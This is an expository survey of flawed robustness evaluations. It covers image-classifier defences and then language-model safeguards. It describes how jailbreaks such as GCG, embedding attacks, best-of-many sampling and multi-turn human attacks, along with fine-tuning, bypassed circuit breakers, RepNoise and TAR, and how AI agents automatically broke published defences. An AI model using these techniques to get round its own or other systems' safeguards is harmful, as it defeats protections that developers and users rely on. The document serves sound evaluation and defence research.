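They cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Later papers nevertheless treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence did not rely on gradient masking, according to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022).

Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights and learns the noise's strength during adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255. In the last column, the attack uses the EOT repair described earlier, averaging each gradient over 25 random draws. The network without noise is deterministic, so averaging would not change its result.

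| Network | No attack | FGSM | 10-step PGD | 10-step PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | – |
| With noise | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise seems to make the network almost ten points more robust under ordinary PGD, but when the attack averages gradients, the noisy network is more than six points less robust than the one without noise.

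The checks probably missed this because most of them compare one attack with another, and the noise had weakened both. PGD still did better than FGSM, as it should, although both were much weaker than they would have been with averaged gradients. Popovic and colleagues took the claim that the defence passes all five checks from its inventors, and don't report rerunning the checks on their own networks. They recommended adding attacks with EOT to the checklist, but noted that even this might not catch every case.

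*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) raises a different objection, that checklists mostly give yes-or-no answers and reveal little about what has happened to the loss. It proposes graded measures of gradient masking instead.

### Six indicators of a failed search

Pintor and colleagues had traced six kinds of failure to lines of the attack algorithm. For each kind, they defined an indicator that a program can compute and paired it with a fix.

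| Indicator | Triggers when | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a stand-in gradient (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies sharply close to the image | Average over random draws (EOT) |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that fails | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | Take more steps or larger ones |
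| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unlimited attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

Two of the indicators need a threshold. For unstable predictions, the evaluator measures the loss L₀ at the image and the losses L₁ to L_s at s random points very close to it, then computes the average relative difference, capped at 1:

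V(x) = min( (1/s) · Σ_i |(L₀ − L_i) / L₀| , 1 )

Pintor and colleagues used 100 points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 of the image and set the threshold at 10%. If the loss changes by 40% over such a short distance, the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the next step. V averaged 0.41 on k-winners-take-all and 1.00 on a defence that randomly transforms each image. It was at most about 0.03 on the other seven networks in the study.

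For incomplete optimisation, the evaluator records the best loss L̂_t found up to each step t, and calculates how much of the total improvement came in the last k of the n steps:

D(x) = |L̂_n − L̂_{n−k}| / (max L̂ − min L̂)

D is the share of an attack's total reduction in loss that comes in its last k steps. The indicator uses k = 10 and triggers if D is at least 1%. Suppose an attack that minimises its loss runs for 50 steps, with a loss of 5.0 at the start, 1.3 after 40 steps and 1.1 at the end. The last ten steps account for 0.2 of the total reduction of 3.9, so D is about 5% and the attack should have run for longer.

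The formula gives odd results in two situations. If an attack runs for only ten steps, the last ten steps are the whole run, so D is 100% whenever the attack makes any progress. On a distilled network, D was 0, as if the attack had converged, because the zero gradient kept the loss from changing. The indicator for unavailable gradients has to detect this second failure.

The order of the tests matters. The evaluator first checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten random images, and makes the corresponding repair if even one image triggers an indicator. The evaluator then runs the attack on all the images and checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If none of these appears and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs it on ten images with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

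### Seven defences before and after repair

Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences, running an approximation of each original evaluation and then a repaired attack. The table gives robust accuracy, measured on 100 images per defence, so differences of one or two points mean little. The APGD column gives the better of two runs, one with cross-entropy loss and one with DLR loss.

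| Defence | Indicators triggered by the original attack | Original | APGD | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unlimited attack failure | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unlimited attack failure | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12% | 0% |
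| Ensemble of diverse networks | Incomplete optimisation, unlimited attack failure | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on nearby decisions | Incomplete optimisation, unlimited attack failure | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unlimited attack failure | 75% | 2% | 3% |

Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. As controls, the study attacked an undefended network and an adversarially trained one with 100 steps of PGD. Their accuracy was 0% and 48%, respectively, and neither triggered any indicator.

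On four of the seven defences, running APGD with both losses worked about as well as diagnosing and repairing the attack. The repairs made a large difference for the other three, where the gradients were noisy or the attack had bypassed part of the defence. Running both losses was also important. On deep neural rejection, which adds an extra output class for suspected adversarial examples, APGD reduced accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with DLR. DLR did worse because the model tended to give all the classes similar scores, which made the denominator of the loss extremely small.

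The results are less impressive as a test of the indicators themselves, because the defences were chosen for their already suspect evaluations and the two thresholds were set using the same networks. However, any threshold for V between 0.1 and 0.3 would have given the same result. Deep neural rejection is the most interesting case because only this team, which included four of the defence's inventors, had broken it.

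An indicator that still triggers after the repairs can show that the measured accuracy is still too high. On k-winners-take-all, the repaired attack had not fully converged on 6% of the images, and the unlimited attack failed on two out of ten. The remaining 9% accuracy was therefore probably too high. An adaptive attack had already reduced the accuracy of another network with the same defence to almost zero.

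### Six models that may have raised a false alarm

Pintor and colleagues also tested six more recent CIFAR-10 models, five of them from RobustBench, using APGD at 8/255. The unlimited attack failed on some images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

That conclusion seems too strong for the five RobustBench models. Their measured accuracy was between 47% and 65%, and the unlimited attack failed on two to five images out of ten. An attack that fails without a limit has a fault at that budget, but it may work well at 8/255. APGD begins with a step of twice the budget, so a huge budget could send it to a region where the loss is flat. The adversarially trained control, which did not trigger the indicator, was attacked with ordinary PGD with a fixed step size. By April 2026, other attacks had lowered AutoAttack's result by 0.4 points or more on only four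 RobustBench entries, none of which was among these five models.

The sixth model's results are more suspicious because it kept 90% accuracy under both versions of APGD, far above the 73.71% of the best model on the 2026 leaderboard, and because the unlimited attack failed on all ten images.

An attack may still be weak even if no indicator triggers. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

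### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues extended the idea of a deliberately insecure model. Their binarisation test changes the last layer of the defended network so that every image has an adversarial example within the budget, then checks whether the original attack can find it. The procedure for each test image is as follows.

1. Draw 999 random points inside the budget around the image, and one point at a corner of the budget, where every pixel has changed by exactly ε. Leave a small gap between the two groups.
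2. Run all 1,000 points and the original image through the defended network, but stop before the last layer. Record the resulting signals, called features.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. The original image and the inner points belong to class 0, and the corner point belongs to class 1.
4. Check that the new layer classifies all of these points correctly. If it can't, skip the image.
5. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from the original image. It succeeds if it finds any point within the budget that the model puts in class 1.

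The corner point is an adversarial example by construction, so R is zero. The model classifies every original image correctly, so A is 100%. The formula for the find rate then becomes q = 1 − M. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, so it equals the attack's find rate on the modified model. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images per defence and required a score of at least 0.95.

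The test keeps the earlier layers because they usually contain most of the obstacles to an attack. If a defence rounds pixels or adds noise, the modified model does too. A new last layer could accidentally remove one obstacle, unusually large logits, which can stop an attack that uses cross-entropy. The test therefore rescales the new layer's weights so that its logits are in the same range as the original's.

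### How hard the test should be

A test is useless if any attack can pass it, so as a control Zimmermann and colleagues attacked each modified model with random points, 200 from inside the perturbation budget and 200 from its corners. If this random attack often succeeds, the adversarial examples are too easy to find, and a high score for the real attack means little.

Training the new layer on more inner points makes the test harder, because the layer then assigns more of the inputs within the budget to class 0. Moving the boundary between the classes closer to the corner point also makes it harder, because fewer points then count as adversarial. Adding more corner points makes the test easier.

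For one defence, making the test harder revealed which attack worked best on the real defence. Its inventors' own PGD attack left it with 32.32% robust accuracy, APGD with 8.16% and FAB with 0.71%. As the test became harder, the scores of PGD, APGD and the random attack fell, while FAB still succeeded every time.

If the test is too hard, though, even a good attack will fail. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. But an evaluator who wants an attack to pass can keep lowering the difficulty. The random control is the main protection against this, so a test score should always appear next to the random attack's success rate.

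### Detectors and the inverted test

Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attack on such a defence has to change the classifier's answer and avoid detection, so the planted point must be one that the detector accepts. The evaluator finds it by drawing corner points until one is not rejected.

An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector was built for the original classifier and may reject few adversarial examples in the modified task. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, in which the attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects. The evaluator plants a point that the detector flags, then reverses the detector's output before running the attack. An attack that takes the detector into account can pass both tests, while one that ignores it should fail at least one.

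They tried this on ML-LOO, a detector that no one had independently re-evaluated. The original attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one, because it targeted only the classifier. They wrote a new attack that also made the network's internal signals resemble those of an ordinary image. The new attack scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

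### Eleven of thirteen evaluations fail

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven. The other two were ML-LOO and a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack scored only 0.04.

That score led to the discovery of a bug in the evaluation code. The code had not frozen the statistics in the network's batch-normalisation layers, so the model changed while the attack was running. Freezing them and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the test score to a perfect 1.0 and cut robust accuracy on the real defence from 60.15% to 1% or less. Because both changes were made at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The test had still pointed to a serious fault in the evaluation before anyone had broken the defence.

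All thirteen evaluations turned out to be weak, so the test missed two of them. The sample contained no sound evaluations of robust defences, so it can't show how often the test would wrongly fail one. The improved attacks give some idea, because four of the thirteen also failed the test even though each had greatly reduced the accuracy of its defence.

Those four failures don't cast doubt on the finding that the defences are broken, because an adversarial example is valid however weak the attack that found it. A low test score matters when somebody wants to conclude that a model is robust because an attack left its accuracy high. For the four improved attacks, a low score suggests that a better attack might lower accuracy further.

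### A sound attack called with the wrong label

One of the two weak evaluations that passed was of EMPIR, a defence by Sen and colleagues that combines networks with different numerical precision. The attack code was correct and got a perfect test score, but the evaluation used it incorrectly. It set the attack to move each image away from the class the model had predicted instead of the true class.

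When the model classifies an image correctly, the predicted label is the true label, and the attack works as intended. But if the model mistakes a cat for a dog, the attack tries to move the image away from "dog" and may turn it into one that the model correctly calls a cat. The evaluation then counts this as a success for the defence.

In a hypothetical example, a model has 80% accuracy and an attack can break every image it classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack should be zero, but if the attack also corrects half of the images the model got wrong, the evaluation will report 10%. Zimmermann and colleagues found that giving the attack the true labels drastically reduced EMPIR's robust accuracy.

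The binarisation test could not have caught this mistake because the modified model classifies every original image correctly, so the predicted and true labels always agree. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the mistake to a software integration bug, where a component works on its own but another part of the program calls it with the wrong input. An evaluator can easily find such a bug by listing the images that the model got wrong before the attack and right afterwards. All of them should count as errors, since the attacker could have left them unchanged.

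The other weak evaluation passed because the test was too easy. Even with 9,999 inner points, the random attack succeeded on more than 75% of the images.

### Why a pass is not enough

Even a correctly used attack can pass the test and still do badly on the real defence, because the test measures how often the attack finds adversarial examples for a modified model. That model has two classes and a new last layer, and its adversarial example is at a random corner of the region of allowed perturbations. The real model's adversarial examples may be harder to find. Defences without an ordinary last layer need their own version of the test, which may be hard to build for some designs.

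In 2024, Zhang and colleagues applied the test to the attack used in the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The attack passed on only 60% of the images, a clear warning that it was too weak. They also plotted the loss around an image and found many sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the random draw.

They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images, averaged over ten runs. CrossMax is the defence's rule for combining predictions from its layers.

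| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

The best combination of attacks brought accuracy down to 10.9%. If R is at most 10.9%, the formula gives AutoAttack a find rate of at most about 35% on the real defence, much lower than its test score of 60%. Using 60% in the formula to correct the original figure would have given an estimated true robust accuracy of about 44%, roughly four times the 10.9% upper bound. A low test score is a reason to distrust an evaluation, but it can't be used to calculate the true robust accuracy.

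As further evidence of robustness, the inventors had shown that when they used the model's gradients to change an image towards a chosen class, the changes looked like that class to a person. Robust models often have this property, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can have it without being robust, as this one did.

Unlike the binarisation test, AttackBench runs attacks on real, unmodified models. But its scores take no account of adversarial examples that every attack misses, which the binarisation test can reveal, so an evaluator can learn something from using both. In their 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues report that a small group of attacks, including APGD, consistently came close to the best known results.

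The sanity checks and indicators would not reveal an attack that exceeds its budget, because such an attack looks unusually strong. In the first version of the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could exceed the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attack's altered images to disk and using a separate program to check them against the original images and the original defence.

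## Language-model safeguards re-measured with changed settings

Tests of language models are harder to check than tests of image classifiers, where anyone can check whether the classifier called a cat a dog and whether the altered image stayed within its perturbation budget ε. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an attack, usually called a jailbreak, succeeds if the model complies anyway. The attacker can normally type anything, so there is no perturbation budget. A person or a program has to read each reply and decide whether it counts as compliance. Researchers then report the attack success rate over a fixed list of harmful requests.

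### From the request to the reply

Before a user's request reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and often adds a system message with general instructions. A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model writes its reply one token at a time, usually with some randomness, until it finishes or reaches a length limit. Each stage has settings that can affect the result.

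Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one attack on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six set-ups that a careful researcher might have chosen. The attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the model's gradients to search for text to add to a request. The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded at any point in the search. Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing models.

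| Chat template | Filter for unusable tokens | Number format | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Hugging Face | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta | From a popular GCG program | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta | Allows characters beyond basic English | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

Leaving out the system message cut the attack success rate by 30 points, so a researcher who forgot it would make the model look much safer. Beyer and colleagues say that the 8-bit version lowered success by 14 points, but they compare it with the Hugging Face row, which uses a different template. With the same template, the difference is 6 points.

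Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Commonly used datasets contain only 100 to 500 requests, and some papers test 40 or 50.

Tokenisation can make a model look more or less robust than it is. GCG chooses tokens directly, but an ordinary user can only submit text. Suppose a tokeniser has tokens for "sun", "flower" and "sunflower" and always uses the longest one that fits. It would encode the typed word "sunflower" as one token, so no typed text can produce "sun" followed directly by "flower". An attack that needs this pair works only inside the researcher's program, and is comparable to an adversarial image that exceeds its perturbation budget.

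*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolkit Beyer helped develop, reports that earlier programs looked for such merges only within the added text and missed those at its edges. Checking the whole conversation ruled out 56.4% of candidate sequences instead of 54.7%. The change is small but affected 94% of 3,000 runs.

Other faults made the attack too weak. An attack that tries to make the reply begin with particular words can target slightly wrong tokens, for example because its code mishandles a space. Correcting such faults raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights, requests and algorithm.

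Processing requests in batches can change the replies too. On six models, batched replies from the standard text-generation function matched the replies to the same requests run alone for only the first 22 tokens on average. With the toolkit's replacement function, they matched for 56 tokens on average, although it did worse on one model. Some chat templates also insert the current date, so a test rerun a month later sends the model a different input.

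### One reply or 392

Because replies vary, an attacker can simply ask again. If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison in which an attack called generation exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. Generation exploitation varies the settings that control how the model picks its next token. Its inventors drew eight replies to each request under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to select the most promising one, whereas GCG got only one reply per request. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the comparison does not show that generation exploitation is the better attack.

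When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under nearly every setting, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose as the settings made replies more varied. The second rate can rise without the first because it depends on how successes are spread across requests. With an average of 20%, 49 tries succeed on just 20% of requests if those requests always succeed and the rest never do, but on practically all requests if each one succeeds 20% of the time.

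They also sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 unmodified requests, 50 times each, and got at least one success on 83% of them. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks had reported an 88% success rate for the best one on this model. The two tests used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak scored on its best of many tries should at least beat simply repeating the unmodified request. The 83% is inflated because some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

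Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates are comparable if they accurately estimate comparable quantities. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance. AdversariaLLM records the queries, time and computation that an attack uses, and counts the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling replies. These records partly make up for the missing ε, since they let researchers compare attacks given the same resources.

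### Errors by the judge

The judge is often another language model. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies about 80% of the replies from each correctly. The expected measured success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. A researcher who knows both error rates for each model can solve the formula for α and recover 50% in both cases.

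A judge with false positives can make a language model look less robust than it is, whereas a valid attack on an image classifier can never understate the classifier's robustness. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models.

Earlier tests also found lower success rates when models produced more tokens, and Chouldechova and colleagues think the judge's error rates may vary with reply length. They recommend reporting the error rates separately for each model and attack. JudgeZoo, a companion package to AdversariaLLM, reimplements 13 published judges and warns users whose settings differ from the originals.

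### Circuit breakers

Refusal training leaves a model able to write harmful text once an attacker gets past the refusal, according to Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their defence instead changes the model's representations, the internal signals from which it produces its reply. Training uses a set of harmful texts x_s and a set of ordinary texts x_r:

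loss = c_s · max(0, cos(r_old(x_s), r_new(x_s))) + c_r · ‖r_old(x_r) − r_new(x_r)‖

Here r_old and r_new are the representations in the original model and in the one being trained. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The first term pushes the representations of harmful text away from their old direction, and the second keeps those of ordinary text where they were. Only the first term has weight at the start of training, but both have equal weight by the end. If the trained model begins a harmful reply, it should then produce nonsense or a refusal.

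Since the method targets the harmful output rather than any particular attack, Zou and colleagues expected it to work against unseen attacks. It cut the average success rate across nine kinds of attack and the unmodified requests from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Scores on general ability hardly changed.

One of the nine attacks works on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens. The attacker changes these numbers directly, as PGD changes pixels, but without any limit. The attack requires access to the model's weights and can create inputs that no text could produce. Zou and colleagues called it unrealistically strong, but reported success rates of only 15.7% on the Mistral model and 9.6% on the Llama model.

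Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, thought these figures suspiciously low, since an unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed. They conceded that this rule might not hold for language models. There may be no input that makes a given model write harmful text, and a defence that had really removed the model's ability to do so would also produce low figures. The figures therefore justified further testing but did not yet refute the defence.

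They kept the original code, step size and judge, and changed three things:

- The update rule. The original attack was very sensitive to its step size, so they used only the sign of the gradient, as PGD does.
- The starting point. The original began from a row of identical letters, which the model tended to go on repeating. They began from a meaningful sentence.
- The number of replies. They drew 20 replies per request over the course of the attack and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

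| Embedding attack | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New update rule and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the fairer measure of how weak the original attack was. The first two changes required no extra computation, and Schwinn and Geisler did no tuning. The original attack was a weak implementation by the strict definition, because a better version of the same attack succeeded about four or five times as often.

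The last row also counts an attack as successful if any of twenty replies succeeds, so part of the rise to 100% comes from counting more replies. If every request had the same 9.6% chance on each independent try, twenty tries with the original attack would have succeeded on 87% of requests. The true figure would probably be lower because some requests are harder than others. But anyone with the weights can draw twenty replies, so 100% is the relevant figure for the safety of an open model.

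The judge is unlikely to have caused the increase. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 random replies it had labelled harmful and found one mistake, on a request that had also produced harmful replies. Among 20 it had labelled harmless, they found three that were harmful.

Their result doesn't overturn the low success rates that Zou and colleagues reported for attacks made of ordinary text. But Zou and colleagues acknowledged a different limitation of those rates, which is that the defence was designed for single-turn conversations. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), human testers who could continue the conversation succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported rates below 10% under automated single-turn attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90%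 of the time against most of the twelve defences tested.

Zou and colleagues had released their code and trained models. Schwinn and Geisler thanked them for this and for helping with the re-evaluation. The exchange went much better than the one over Sabre.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it, and a little fine-tuning is often enough to remove refusal training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tested two defences designed to prevent this. One of them, RepNoise (Rosati and colleagues, 2024), trains a model to turn its representations of harmful questions into random noise. Rosati and colleagues reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples.

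*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces the other defence, TAR (tamper attack resistance). TAR first scrambles the representations of hazardous knowledge in a similar way, then simulates fine-tuning attacks of up to 64 steps and adjusts the weights so that the attacks make little progress. The test is a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. Guessing gives 25%, and the undefended model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scores about 71%. A high score after fine-tuning means the attacker has recovered the knowledge.

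The attack in these tests is a training run, so its result can depend on the order of the data. The RepNoise code always used the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times, the published figures fell within the range of their results. But at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

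They also ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. For each attack, the best of the five runs exceeded 60%. Repeating a training run with a new seed serves the same purpose here as a PGD restart, and requires only more computing time from the attacker.

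The TAR code was supposed to shuffle the data, but a software library overrode the seeds that users chose. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the fault and found that every data order in their tests had already occurred during the defence's training, so the tests could not measure how well TAR would work with a new order.

Qi and colleagues then replaced the training code with a version based on Hugging Face's widely used trainer. Attacks on both defences became more consistent, and RepNoise was as vulnerable as the undefended model. One likely reason is a bug in the original RepNoise attack, which computed the loss on the question and the padding (filler that makes all examples equally long) as well as on the answer. The attack therefore partly trained the model to predict filler. The new code also sampled replies at random, whereas the old code always chose the most likely token, so the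 change of trainer may not explain the whole difference.

Another fault in the RepNoise data was that about three quarters of the test examples also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. This overlap could have made the defence look either stronger or weaker than it is.

In the attacks that TAR resisted, the first training steps were so unstable that they probably damaged the model. With a different but ordinary learning-rate schedule, training was stable and consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge, with about the same amount of computation. TAR therefore seems to have worked partly by disrupting the attacker's optimiser, much as gradient masking does in image classifiers. Fine-tuning on data that TAR was not meant to make the model forget also restored much of the accuracy, which suggests that the hazardous knowledge was still in the model.

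The first released version of TAR also failed a test that needed no fine-tuning. Its score rose from 24.0% without a chat template to 39.8% when only the token that marks the start of a text was added. With the full template, and with people or GPT-4o reading the whole answer, it scored above 45%. The original evaluation compared only the model's scores for the letters A to D as the next token, so it did not count knowledge that appeared in longer answers.

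Averaging results across attacks hid weaknesses, as it had in DEEPSEC. Tamirisa and colleagues tested 28 attacks and reported the mean, but 20 of them were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Two of the 28 used a lighter form of fine-tuning that largely broke the defence. If these two restored accuracy to 65% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the mean would be 27.9%, and the defence would appear almost completely successful.

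### How TAR changed after the re-evaluation

Qi and colleagues checked their reimplementations of both defences with the inventors. Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile found that the data meant to preserve TAR's general abilities contained much of the material TAR was supposed to forget. They removed this material and trained a second version, which Qi and colleagues used for most of their tests at the inventors' request.

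The second version held up when the prompt format changed, with scores on hazardous questions staying low, between 24.3% and 28.1%, in all four formats tested. The fine-tuning attacks described above still broke it. The defence also made the model much less useful. It often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions, and it solved 4.8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model.

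Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that robustness after 1,000 steps depended on the order of the data. They now base their claim on 500 steps, where they found consistent resistance to nearly all the attacks, and average each result over three seeds. This narrower claim is easier to test, but an attacker can train for longer and keep the best of several runs, so Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the defence's worst result over all seeds.

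### Longer attacks and common tests

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a newer defence, which filters hazardous material out of a model's initial training data so that a later attacker has less knowledge to recover. The tests included 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, twenty times as many as in TAR's revised claim. Step counts on different models and data are only roughly comparable, but this is a much more demanding test than those TAR originally failed.

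Even so, the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the attack's 10,000 steps cost only about $200. It points out that the models were relatively small, and that nobody seems to have rigorously studied how the number of steps needed grows with model size.

Researchers have also begun to build common tests. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that papers on tamper resistance differ in their attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success, and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models within one framework. *TamperTest* presents a tool that measures a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning, not just before and after. This would help evaluate a defence like TAR, whose resistance was steady for 500 steps and then became erratic, because the result would not depend on when the evaluator stopped.

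Fine-tuning may also be the wrong attack to concentrate on. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own computers may not need to change its weights, since they can alter its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. A safeguard that withstands thousands of training steps could still fail against prompt or representation changes, so evaluators need to test against these methods separately.

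## Attacks written by AI agents

Carlini changed very little code to break Sabre, but he first had to understand the defence well enough to know what to change. The search for adversarial examples itself has been automatic since FGSM. *The Attacker Moves Second* points out that this is unusual in computer security, where the best attacks mostly depend on human ingenuity. PGD breaks image defences far better than any person could by hand, but somebody still has to adapt it to each defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this work could not be automated. By 2025 Tramèr and Carlini were testing AI agents on it, using language models that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next.

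### How AutoAdvExBench works

The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* measures how many published defences an agent can break on its own. Its developers started from nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to the preprint site arXiv in ten years. They used a simple text classifier to narrow these to about 10,000 on adversarial machine learning, then used the language model GPT-4o to pick out 1,652 that might propose a defence. From a varied set of 211 papers with public code, they excluded most because of outdated software, missing instructions and similar problems. The final benchmark has 51 implementations from 46 papers, including ALP, k-winners-take-all and three versions of Sabre.

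The developers added 24 defences from a self-study course that Carlini and Kurakin wrote in 2020. The course also uses defences from the literature, but simplifies them so that they are easy to analyse.

An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It can also receive the paper describing the defence, though this didn't help in early experiments. It must return altered versions of the images that stay within the budget, which is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 on MNIST. The score depends only on how the defence classifies the altered images. An attack succeeds if it leaves the defence with less than half of its original accuracy.

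No agent could score 100% by this rule. In the benchmark, TRADES has 85.4% accuracy without an attack, so an attack would have to push it below 42.7%. The TRADES networks that Pang and colleagues trained kept more than 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, so an agent that fails on TRADES may have made no mistake. Several other entries, like TRADES, use adversarial training.

### Teaching versions and research code

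Language models that had to write an attack in one go broke none of the defences, even with eight attempts at each. The developers therefore built an agent that works in four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations the agent completed each stage for, using two models from the AI company Anthropic.

| Stage | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the defence into a function from image to class probabilities | 15 | 31 |
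| Make the function differentiable | 12 | 22 |
| Run a working FGSM attack | 8 | 13 |
| Extend it to PGD | 6 | 11 |

Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had computed a gradient. Many defences alter the image with ordinary Python code that is hard to convert. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. None got a result against ALP either, although Engstrom and colleagues had broken it by running standard PGD for more steps.

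The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from July 2025, has newer scores:

| Agent | Teaching versions broken | Research implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The developers attribute the gap to the code in research projects, where the weakness may be hidden among a thousand unrelated lines. The failures at the first stage support this explanation, but the collections also contain different defences, and some in the research collection are robust. If ten of the 51 research implementations could keep half their accuracy against any attack, the combined agents would have broken 46% of the rest. That is still far below 87%, so robust defences probably explain only a small part of the gap.

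These seem to be the latest published scores, but Claude Opus 4 is now well over a year old, and current agents would probably do much better. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as a step change in turning software flaws into working attacks. This evidence is indirect, because skill with unfamiliar code would help most at the first stage and might help less in recognising a misleading gradient.

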